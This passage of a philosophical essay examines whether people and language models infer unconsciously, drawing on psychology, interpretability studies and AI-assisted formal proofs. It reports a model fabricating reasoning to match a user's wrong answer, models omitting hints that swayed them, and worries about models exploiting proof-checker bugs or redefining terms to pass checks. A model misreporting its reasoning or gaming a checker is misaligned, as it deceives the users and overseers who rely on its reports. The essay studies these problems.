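In Tal and Mudrik's second experiment, people looked for the hidden items after the main task. On trials where they said they had seen nothing, they still picked the right instruction 58 per cent of the time and the right digits 53 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. These scores could mean that people used information they did not experience, as blindsight patients seem to, or that they had faint experiences and dismissed them.

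Later reports can also miss conscious experiences because people forget them. Sanders and colleagues (2017) put a tight cuff on one forearm of each of 260 surgical patients before giving them a muscle-paralysing drug, so that the hand could still move. After the anaesthetic had taken effect, they asked the patients to squeeze. Twelve squeezed, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. None of the patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation. A researcher relying on their later reports would have counted all twelve as unconscious.

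Katlowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, recorded single brain cells in anaesthetised patients. The cells responded differently to an odd tone in a series, and this difference grew over about ten minutes, as it would if the brain were learning the pattern. When the researchers played speech, the cells' activity carried information about the meaning and grammar of words, including upcoming ones. Most anaesthetised patients do not respond to commands, so much of this processing probably happens without experience. The study shows that the brain still processes meanings under anaesthesia, but not that it draws any conclusion from them.

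Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning and report. People can report only what is access conscious. If experience can occur without access, as Block thinks, a missing report shows only that the information was not available for reporting. The studies therefore show at most that people can make inferences without reportable awareness. Better tests cannot settle whether those inferences also occur without experience, which would require a further theory.

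### Logic at first glance

In philosophers' examples of unconscious inference, the person knows the premises and is unaware only of the step from them to the conclusion. For example, someone who has seen the forecast works out overnight, without noticing, that her bike ride will have to be cancelled. Research on quick reasoning comes closer to these examples than studies that hide the premises, because people can see the premises but have little time to think about them.

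The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, since the same form would prove that dogs are flowers. Many people call it valid. In *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), people gave an immediate answer, against a deadline and while memorising a pattern of dots, and then answered again after thinking for as long as they liked. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it the first time. Psychologists used to assume that such people first feel drawn to the wrong answer and then correct themselves by careful thought. Wim De Neys calls the ability to answer correctly at once "logical intuition".

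When people respond so quickly to an argument, they may not be detecting its logic. In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022) used arguments that look valid or invalid but whose conclusions logic neither proves nor rules out. When they asked people only whether the conclusion was believable, an argument's appearance affected the answers just as much as real validity did. People seem to respond to surface features that usually go with validity, much as Dennett's frog responds to features that usually go with flies. This makes them reliable in ordinary cases but liable to fail when someone constructs an invalid argument with those features.

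The people in these experiments had no time to ask themselves whether the premises supported the conclusion. Boghossian could say that they tacitly took the premises to support it, but the researchers did not need to assume this to predict their answers.

### From people to other reasoners

Experiments like these show that consciousness clearly helps people reason, since they do much better with premises they can see. With better methods, researchers might also settle whether people can ever complete an inference without consciousness. On present evidence, they may manage a single familiar step, but reports of longer unconscious inferences have not held up well.

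Neither answer would settle whether every possible reasoner needs consciousness. Suppose people could never combine two premises unconsciously. Under global workspace theory, the reason would be that combining premises takes many brain systems, and information in a human brain becomes conscious when many systems can use it. The small machine also combines premises, but it need not do so the way a human brain does. Results from people alone cannot show whether a machine with its own workspace would be conscious, which is a question about the theory.

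If people turned out to do long deductions in their sleep, Smithies could accept this, as he already accepts the overnight conclusion about the bike ride. Every participant in these studies is conscious for most of the day. No experiment has compared them with a person who is never conscious but otherwise the same, and it is hard to see how one could.

### How often a felt insight is right

People sometimes work out an answer step by step, and sometimes it comes to them all at once with a feeling of "aha!" Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, compared the two in four experiments with different kinds of puzzle. In one kind, the solver finds a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "crab", "pine" and "sauce". After each answer, people said whether they had reached it by insight or analysis. On these word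 puzzles, 94 per cent of the insight answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of the analytic ones. On visual puzzles, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent.

Salvi and colleagues think solutions reached by insight are more often correct because an insight arrives only when unconscious work on the puzzle is complete, while someone working step by step may run out of time and guess. In support, they found that people who tended to solve by analysis gave more wrong answers, while people who tended to solve by insight more often gave no answer. The feeling may therefore be a sign that an answer is correct without helping to make it correct. These puzzles also suit insight unusually well, because anyone who thinks of "apple" can confirm it in a second by trying "crab apple", "pineapple" and "apple sauce". A wrong word may never produce the feeling because it fails this check.

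In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" can produce a small "aha!", but it gives no evidence about which metal is lightest. Even so, people rated both true and false statements as more likely to be true when they had solved the anagram, and the effect was larger when they reported an "aha!"

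In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues replicated this result as part of an experiment with 3,000 people, and found the same effect for broad claims about life, such as the claim that people's core qualities are fixed. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, the effect appeared only when the "aha!" came at the same time as the claim.

The two teams' findings are compatible. In the puzzles, the feeling came from solving the problem it seemed to be about, while in the anagram experiments it came from solving a different problem, and people could not tell the difference. A rationalist such as BonJour can say that people in the anagram experiments only seemed to have an insight into the claim, and that real insight is more than a feeling. This distinction is reasonable but of little use to a person who has only the feeling to go on. She needs another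 way to check whether her insight is real, such as trying the word in each place or looking for a counterexample.

### The feeling of rightness

Less dramatic feelings accompany everyday reasoning. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition*, gave 300 people problems in logic and probability. Each person gave a first answer, rated how right it felt, and could then reconsider for as long as they wanted. When the first answer felt less right, people thought for longer and were more likely to change it. The feeling seems to help people decide when to stop thinking.

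It also depended on how easily the first answer had come. Ease is often a good guide, because people answer familiar and simple problems both more easily and more accurately. But ease can have other causes. In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) briefly showed people additions made of dots instead of numerals. People were more likely to accept an addition when the dots formed symmetrical patterns, which are easier to take in, whether or not the total was correct.

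In Shea's account of inference, a thinker has an epistemic feeling of how reliable the move from premises to conclusion is. This feeling plays the role that Boghossian gives to taking the premises to support the conclusion. A feeling is not a further belief, so it does not need its own inference, and a toddler or a dog could have one. The experiments give some evidence that such feelings exist and guide thinking, but also suggest that the feeling of reliability is only fairly reliable.

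The experiments by Thompson and her colleagues do not show that anything has to be *felt*. They measured ratings, thinking times and changes of mind. An unfelt brain signal that registered how easily an answer came, and prolonged thinking when it came with difficulty, would produce the same times and changes of mind. If the woman's zombie twin took part, the results would be identical. Kornblith's doubts about reflection also apply to the extra thinking, since the feeling may lead people to reconsider answers that were right.

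### Frege's fifth law

Frege's error about sets shows that insight can fail an expert who has thought about a subject for years. Russell refuted the fifth of Frege's basic laws. His letter describing the contradiction reached Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was already at the printer.

Frege admitted in an appendix that he had never found his fifth law as self-evident as the others. In the first volume, he had already predicted that any dispute over his system would concern this law. His sense of what was obvious had therefore helped him identify the weakest of his laws, but his doubt was not strong enough to stop him from relying on it. The repair he proposed in the appendix also failed. The logician Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the new law leads to a contradiction if at least two objects exist.

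BonJour replies that in such cases only further insight revealed the mistake. Russell had to see that the contradiction followed, and everyone else had to see that a contradiction cannot be true. This fairly describes what happened in 1902. But Russell's argument takes only a few steps, each of which follows a rule, so a proof checker can confirm them all without insight. A program could also search for contradictions and reject any set of axioms that produced one.

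Frege's next step, deciding which axiom to blame, would be harder to mechanise. A contradiction shows that at least one axiom is false, but not which one. Frege blamed the right one because it had always seemed less certain to him than the rest. To do the same, a program would need an accurate measure of how far to trust each axiom, whether or not the program felt any doubt.

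## What happens inside a language model when it draws a conclusion

Nobody writes rules of inference into a language model, so researchers who want to know how it reaches a conclusion have to examine its calculations. Unlike psychologists, they can record every number in the system they study, pause the calculation, change a few numbers and let it continue. Their results bear on whether a model's conclusions depend on how its premises are logically related or only on which words usually go together.

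### Steps that appear in neither question nor answer

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It continued with "Austin". A person would work this out by first identifying the state as Texas. The model might have done something similar, or it might have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" because these words often occur together.

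A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. The final version of the list determines how likely each possible next word is. Single numbers seldom mean much, but some patterns of numbers appear mostly when the text concerns a particular subject, such as Texas. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to pick out such patterns and traced which ones strengthened which. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas pattern strengthened the Texas pattern, which combined with patterns for capitals to favour "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through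 Texas.

Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method, the *Jacobian lens*. Let *h* be the list of numbers at a middle layer and *f* the list at the last layer. They calculated how much each number in *f* would change if each number in *h* changed slightly, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

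*J* = average of ∂*f*/∂*h*

Multiplying *h* by *J* and reading the result as if it were the last layer's output gives a ranking of words. The top words are those that *h* generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never produces them in this text.

When the text was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the ranking in the middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the space of possible lists. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that fits the swapped-in word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other trials, the model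 may have computed its answer in a different way, or the direction for a single word may have matched its internal state poorly.

The swap would also work if the "spider" direction already had some "8" mixed into it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it worked out "8".

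Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general "Frenchness" to "is a capital" and get Paris without representing France. Nanda thinks the difference in timing is evidence against this. But when he and his students repeated the work on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some of the questions he examined. Some apparent two-step inferences may therefore take only one step.

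Arithmetic gives clearer evidence. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and wrote down only the answer, the lens showed 21 rising to the top of the ranking, then 42 in a later layer, and finally 49 in the last few layers.

### Chains of association and general rules

A series of steps can be mere association rather than an inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. "Spins webs" might simply activate "spider", and "spider" and "legs" together might activate "eight". The swap would also change the answer of a system that worked this way.

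Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the same representation to answer different questions. They replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, the same way each time, while it answered questions about France's capital, language and continent, and it gave China's instead. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. A simple link from France to Paris could not produce this, but a richer network of associations might, since "China" and "capital" could together bring up "Beijing". A general rule should also work on material that is new to the model.

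Yukang Yang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by showing models groups of arbitrary word fragments. In some groups, the third item repeated the first (the pattern ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). After a couple of examples, the model had to complete a new group. The researchers identified three stages of processing in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Some components replaced the fragments with something like the variables A and B, others predicted which variable came next, and a third set retrieved the fragment that this variable stood for. Copying the activity of these components from a run on one pattern into a run on the other made the model more likely to give the answer that matched the copied activity. This is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, because the process depends on how the items are arranged and not on what they are. But completing a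 pattern is much simpler than drawing a conclusion from premises.

Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for a mechanism that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, might use to complete syllogisms. Given "all A are B" and "all B are C", the model had to complete "therefore all A are". They found components that suppressed B, the term the premises share, which left C as the most likely continuation. This mechanism worked when the terms were letters, but when they were real words, other components that carried general knowledge also affected the result.

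Suppressing the shared term is an imperfect substitute for logic. A mechanism that did only this would also infer "all A are C" from "all A are B" and "all C are B". People make this mistake when they conclude that roses are flowers because both need water. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models made this kind of mistake much as people do. The models judged validity better when logic and common belief agreed, and tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

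A model may have a rule of inference even if believable content influences its conclusions. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind can have a rule built in while something else often interferes, and GPT-2 seems to be a small example. The Jacobian lens cannot show whether larger models have such rules. An inference in this sense has to depend on how its parts fit together, and, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model combines them.

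### Whether the written steps are the model's reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The woman who knew it had rained had a good reason to believe the streets were wet, but she believed it because of her horoscope. Similarly, a model's written steps might be a good argument for its answer without having led to it.

A model's explanation of how it reached a conclusion is a poor guide to what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the many cases in which people sincerely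 misdescribe their own thinking.

Steps that come before the answer are different, because the model reads them as it chooses each new word, but they can still be misleading. A user asked the same model for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down, and said he had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Although the multiplication was correct, the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would give it. The real cosine is about 0.76, so the right answer is 3.

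In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models leave out such influences. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the written reasoning was at best an incomplete account of why the model gave its answer, though the model may have relied on the written steps as well as the hint.

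An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives better evidence that a model's written steps contribute to its reasoning. At each position in the text, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was about to output. This badly damaged the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, but did much less damage when it could write out its working. They conclude that the written working stored intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to store internally.

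A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a word. It can continue the calculation by writing the word down and reading it back. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that models of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they can write intermediate steps. For a long enough problem, then, the model has to do part of the calculation through the written text, though in principle this could work without the words meaning to the model what they mean to a reader. On an easy problem, the model may have computed its answer before it writes anything.

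Someone who only wants to know whether a model's answer is true can often ignore whether the model based it on the steps it wrote. If the premises are true and every written step is valid, the conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. How it got there matters for predicting what the model will do next time, and for deciding whether it deserves any credit for reasoning well.

### The J-space

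Gurnee and colleagues call the space formed by small combinations of these word directions the *J-space*. Usually about 25 of the directions are noticeably active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity but have a disproportionate effect on its reasoning. In another experiment with two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of each intermediate concept into the part inside the J-space and the larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

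The model does not need the J-space for everything. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text was Spanish must therefore also have been available outside the J-space, in a form that guided the model's writing but not its answers to questions.

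In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that Claude without its J-space interacts normally but loses its "higher-order cognitive functions". The detailed results are more mixed. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, many of which people would find hard, while translation and summarising got much worse. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

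The paper is named after the global workspace theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, a conscious machine would need to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. In one test they inspired, the model read a passage that hinted at France without naming it, and was then asked to name either that country or a different one. With "France" removed from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked, but when it had to name another country, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Similarly, people need conscious control most when they have to resist an automatic response.

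Dehaene and Naccache also list large differences between the brain and language models. Activity in a brain circulates and can sustain itself, while activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each word and feeds back only through the text. The model also has no body, and its connections store no lasting memory of a conversation.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious in the same external commentary. They accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. But those representations might become available through many separate mechanisms, in which case there would be no single workspace. The theory also describes a workspace that connects specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the model has such modules.

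### Access without an answer about experience

The swaps test almost exactly what Block meant by access consciousness. They show that changing the contents of the J-space changes both the model's conclusions and what it says it was thinking of. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "lightning" while the model read a question about whether anyone had planted a thought in it, the model usually reported lightning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes experiments that inserted concepts into models, and concludes that models have a limited, functional ability to report their own states.

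None of this shows that the model has subjective experience. A philosophical zombie has no experience, but by definition it would have a working global workspace and report its contents correctly. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experience, and one of their results shows why its own words are weak evidence. When they removed part of the J-space, the model's descriptions of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone long out of touch. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general.

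Dehaene and Naccache expect the remaining question to disappear once scientists fully understand how conscious information is processed. Butlin and his colleagues remain very uncertain. They point out that the theory came from comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, so it could easily leave out something that every human brain has and a computer lacks, such as living cells or a body to regulate. The evidence therefore gives Smithies no reason to change his mind, because he could accept every finding about the J-space and still say that it holds z-liefs.

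### Whether language models think, infer or associate

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if, in most cases, the beliefs it starts from entail or support the ones it ends with. Their first premise is that thinkers are rational. They say that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it was not a thinker. Their second premise is that language models are not rational. They argue that a model's starting beliefs would be about statistical patterns among words, and such beliefs do not support conclusions about the world.

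Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise, because a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still thinks the pupil made one. This is a good reply for occasional mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a system that is always wrong, and it is less clear that such a system would be inferring.

The second premise now looks weaker. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its J-space contained the English word "big". Replacing "big" with "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". It is hard to describe a state as being only about the words of one language if it plays the same role in two. Nanda is less persuaded by this result than by the others, because a word and its translation may have similar directions anyway.

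Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that models infer explanations, even when they appear to. A model asked why a lawn is wet may suggest rain, but they think it does so because texts about wet lawns mention rain. In their view, it generates plausible explanations from learned associations and cannot check them against the world. That last point is right for a model with no access to the world. But their broader claim, that only correlations in the training data drive the process, does not distinguish between associating "Dallas" directly with "Austin" and reaching "Austin" through an intermediate step, Texas. A model can learn either from correlations in text, but intervening on its representation of Texas changes the answer only in the second case.

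By a more generous standard, models clearly infer. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, says they succeed at general inference, meaning that they regularly draw reasonable conclusions across most of the subjects people reason about, and do more than repeat memorised text. He credits language itself, which makes prediction manageable by leaving out most of the detail in a situation. *War and Peace*, for example, takes up about as much computer memory as half a minute of very poor video. Rothschild also thought models were weak at careful logic and mathematics, but later models have made that judgement out of date.

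Gottlieb and colleagues would reply that a system can have an ability that involves inference without itself inferring. Seeing depends on inference-like processes in the visual system, but nobody says a person infers whenever she sees. This reply fits a model's silent processing better than its written reasoning, in which the steps appear in the output and affect what the model writes next.

Kempt and Lavie base their argument on those written steps. They argue that models learned to imitate people thinking aloud, and then learned to try different approaches and correct themselves through training that rewarded correct answers. They consider this simulated reasoning a kind of reasoning, although it can break down unexpectedly because it lacks common sense and experience of the world. Their title implies that reasoning is like addition, in that simulating it amounts to doing it, whereas Searle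 would say that a simulation leaves out the understanding that reasoning requires. Kempt and Lavie do not claim that the models understand, so the disagreement is partly about whether "reasoning" should cover solving problems step by step without understanding.

### Frozen weights and changing activations

Gottlieb and colleagues think language models probably only associate, if they think at all. They adapt a test from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, on which reasons can change an inference but not an association. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may still feel ill at the smell after learning that poison caused the sickness. The association weakens only if she smells lutefisk repeatedly without getting sick, or comes to connect the smell with something pleasant.

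They apply this test to the ways of changing a language model. Further training on text resembles repeated exposure. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after training on enough ordinary text. Training on people's ratings resembles reward and punishment. Changing a setting to make the output more random is more like interfering with a brain, and we cannot learn from it what kind of transition was there before.

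The way a system learned a transition does not settle what kind of transition it is, since a pupil may learn to reason correctly by getting good and bad marks. What distinguishes the pupil is that she also responds to reasons. So the case depends on chatting, where a user can tell the model that Baltimore is not in Texas and watch its answers change. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this is a response to reasons:

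1. Nothing can be a thinker's reason unless the thinker believes it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. Chatting does not change the weights.
4. So nothing a user says in a chat can become the model's reason.

The third step is true of ordinary use, but the second is doubtful. Weights are a natural place to store lasting knowledge, such as that Paris is in France. The *activations*, the lists of numbers that the model calculates from the text it is given, change with every word. Suppose a user mentions that her sister Ana has moved to Lisbon, and later asks what currency Ana will need. The model outputs "euros", but if the user then explains that she meant Warsaw, it outputs "złoty". The weights contain nothing about Ana. Something in the activations must therefore carry the information about where she lives, combine it with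 stored knowledge about currencies, and guide the model's answers until the user corrects it, which is much of what a belief does. The swap experiments support this comparison, because they leave the weights unchanged and the conclusion still changes to match what the altered activations represent.

A person can make an inference and soon forget it. Someone who cannot form new long-term memories may hear that it is raining, conclude that the streets are wet, fetch her boots and forget the whole episode ten minutes later. So the fact that these states vanish when the conversation ends does not show that the model made no inference, although Gottlieb and colleagues could object that beliefs last. But they also count passing judgements as thoughts, and it is hard to see why a passing judgement could not be someone's reason while it lasted.

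We should even expect fixed weights if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about inference. On their account, a rule such as *modus ponens* is part of the mind's architecture, and learning something new adds a premise without changing the rule. In a language model, the weights could hold the rule and the activations the premises.

This does not show that models have beliefs, since a model may use what a user says as an actor uses a script, and may continue a story about flying pigs just as readily. It also does not show that the step from Lisbon to euros follows a general rule, since two cues could produce it by association. But frozen weights do not rule out inference. To show that models only associate, Gottlieb and colleagues would need evidence about how one set of activations leads to the next. The experiments with arbitrary patterns and with arithmetic suggest that some of those transitions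 are more than associations.

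## What an artificial system needs in order to reason reliably

A user who only wants true answers needs to know how often a language model's steps go wrong, but doesn't have to settle whether the model infers or associates. Even a small error rate can make a long argument unreliable. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each step would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

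Engineers can make the reasoning steps more accurate or add a way to find errors afterwards. In most cases, a mechanism with the right effect is enough for either, although people still have to understand a few things about it. Someone who agrees with BonJour might instead expect both to depend on seeing what follows from what.

### Valid steps and doubtful premises

Truth-preserving rules add no errors, however long the chain of reasoning, and the small machine applies its rule without insight. But valid steps can't make up for doubtful premises. If a valid argument has ten premises that are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10 × 1 per cent, so the conclusion is at least 90 per cent likely to be true. With a hundred such premises, that upper limit reaches 100 per cent, so the calculation no longer guarantees any minimum probability for the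 conclusion.

Most everyday reasoning uses steps that only make a conclusion probable, and such steps can't always be chained together. If a street-cleaning lorry has just passed, the street is probably wet. If a street is wet, it has probably rained. Each step is reasonable alone, but chaining them leads from the lorry to rain, even though a passing lorry isn't evidence of rain. A program could avoid this mistake by storing a probability for every combination of lorries, rain and wet streets, and calculating how likely rain is given everything it has recorded.

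Checking every combination of facts soon becomes impractical, because thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Programs and people both need shortcuts that leave out whatever is irrelevant. Fodor doubted that a process sensitive only to the form of single sentences could choose these shortcuts well. Language models often seem to choose them well, but there is no proof that they will, whereas *modus ponens* has been proved never to lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

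### Guessing and checking

A system can also be reliable when most of its attempts fail, as long as something else rejects the failures. Suppose a program writes a correct proof on 5 per cent of its attempts, and a checker never accepts a wrong one. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the program finds a proof about 99.4 per cent of the time.

This works only if the attempts are independent. If the program succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts at half the problems and can never solve the others, its average is still 5 per cent, but 100 attempts will solve only about half the problems.

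A checker that occasionally accepts wrong proofs is much less useful on hard problems, where few attempts are right. If a fraction *p* of attempted proofs are right, and the checker accepts all of these along with a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is 5 per cent and *f* is one in a thousand, this share is about 98 per cent. The table shows how it falls as correct attempts become rarer.

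| Correct attempts | Checker accepts 1 wrong proof in 1,000 | Checker accepts 1 wrong proof in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |

If one attempt in 100,000 at a problem is right, nearly everything accepted by a checker that passes one wrong proof in a thousand will be wrong. A stronger checker might pass only one wrong proof in a million. Requiring two of the weaker checkers to accept each proof would match that rate only if their mistakes were independent.

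A program that searches for proofs needs some chance of finding one, and the checker that verifies them needs to apply its rules correctly. Neither needs to understand why a proof works.

### Training against a checker

Training can make a model's steps more reliable by strengthening whatever led to answers that passed a check, but it also strengthens any trick that gets a wrong answer past the check. In the example with a 98 per cent success rate, wrong proofs passed the checker only by chance. If the program learned to exploit a fault in the checker, so that half its wrong proofs got through, only about 10 per cent of accepted proofs would be right. The checker's record from before the training would then no longer indicate how reliable it is.

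In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the required proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on the proof language Lean, describes this worry in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not seen an agent exploit a bug this way unless asked to, but people found a number of bugs that year in Lean's kernel and in other checkers.

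Breitner responded by building a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This removes much of the need to trust the programmer. Gödel's second theorem implies that, if Lean's axioms are consistent, no proof using only those axioms could establish this for the whole of Lean's logic. Such a proof therefore needs a further assumption, and people have to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

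Some tricks work even when the checker has no fault. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is honest, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Automatic checks catch three of the tricks, for example by listing the axioms that each proof uses. The other three pass every kernel because they change what the statement means. For instance, if a file defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 is prime by that definition, and somebody has to read the definition to notice.

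### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was a test of all this on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers *s*. A standard method extends the function to values of *s* for which the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. This implies that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible.

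According to Alpöge's letter about the proof, quoted at length by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and Claude then supplied many of the decisive ideas. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, but a central tool in Stepanov's proof has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that the chain should have about √*X* links for a sum over primes up to *X*.

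*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, and hardest, establishes an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would conflict with this limit, so there are none. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs any zero with real part less than ½, apart from −2, −4 and so on, with one whose real part is greater than ½. Since the second stage rules those out, all the remaining zeros must have real part ½.

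The mathematician Michael Rubinstein spent the next day checking the 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted them, and that nanoda, an independently written kernel, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the same day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several checkers, including con-leche, and ran them on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

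Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that people gave directions and suggestions, but Claude wrote all of the code. Sernau's approach was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications across the whole proof, and then condense it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original takes about 21 hours to build on a powerful server, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. When Rubinstein tested the short version, six kernels accepted it, and a comparison confirmed that it proves exactly the same statements as the original.

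No mathematician could have confirmed 17 million lines by having an insight at each step. The result therefore shows that a system can reach a hard, previously unknown truth, and people can confirm it, without anyone seeing that each step follows. Insight may still have played a part, since Alpöge's choice of direction may well have depended on it, and Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics.

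### What people still had to understand

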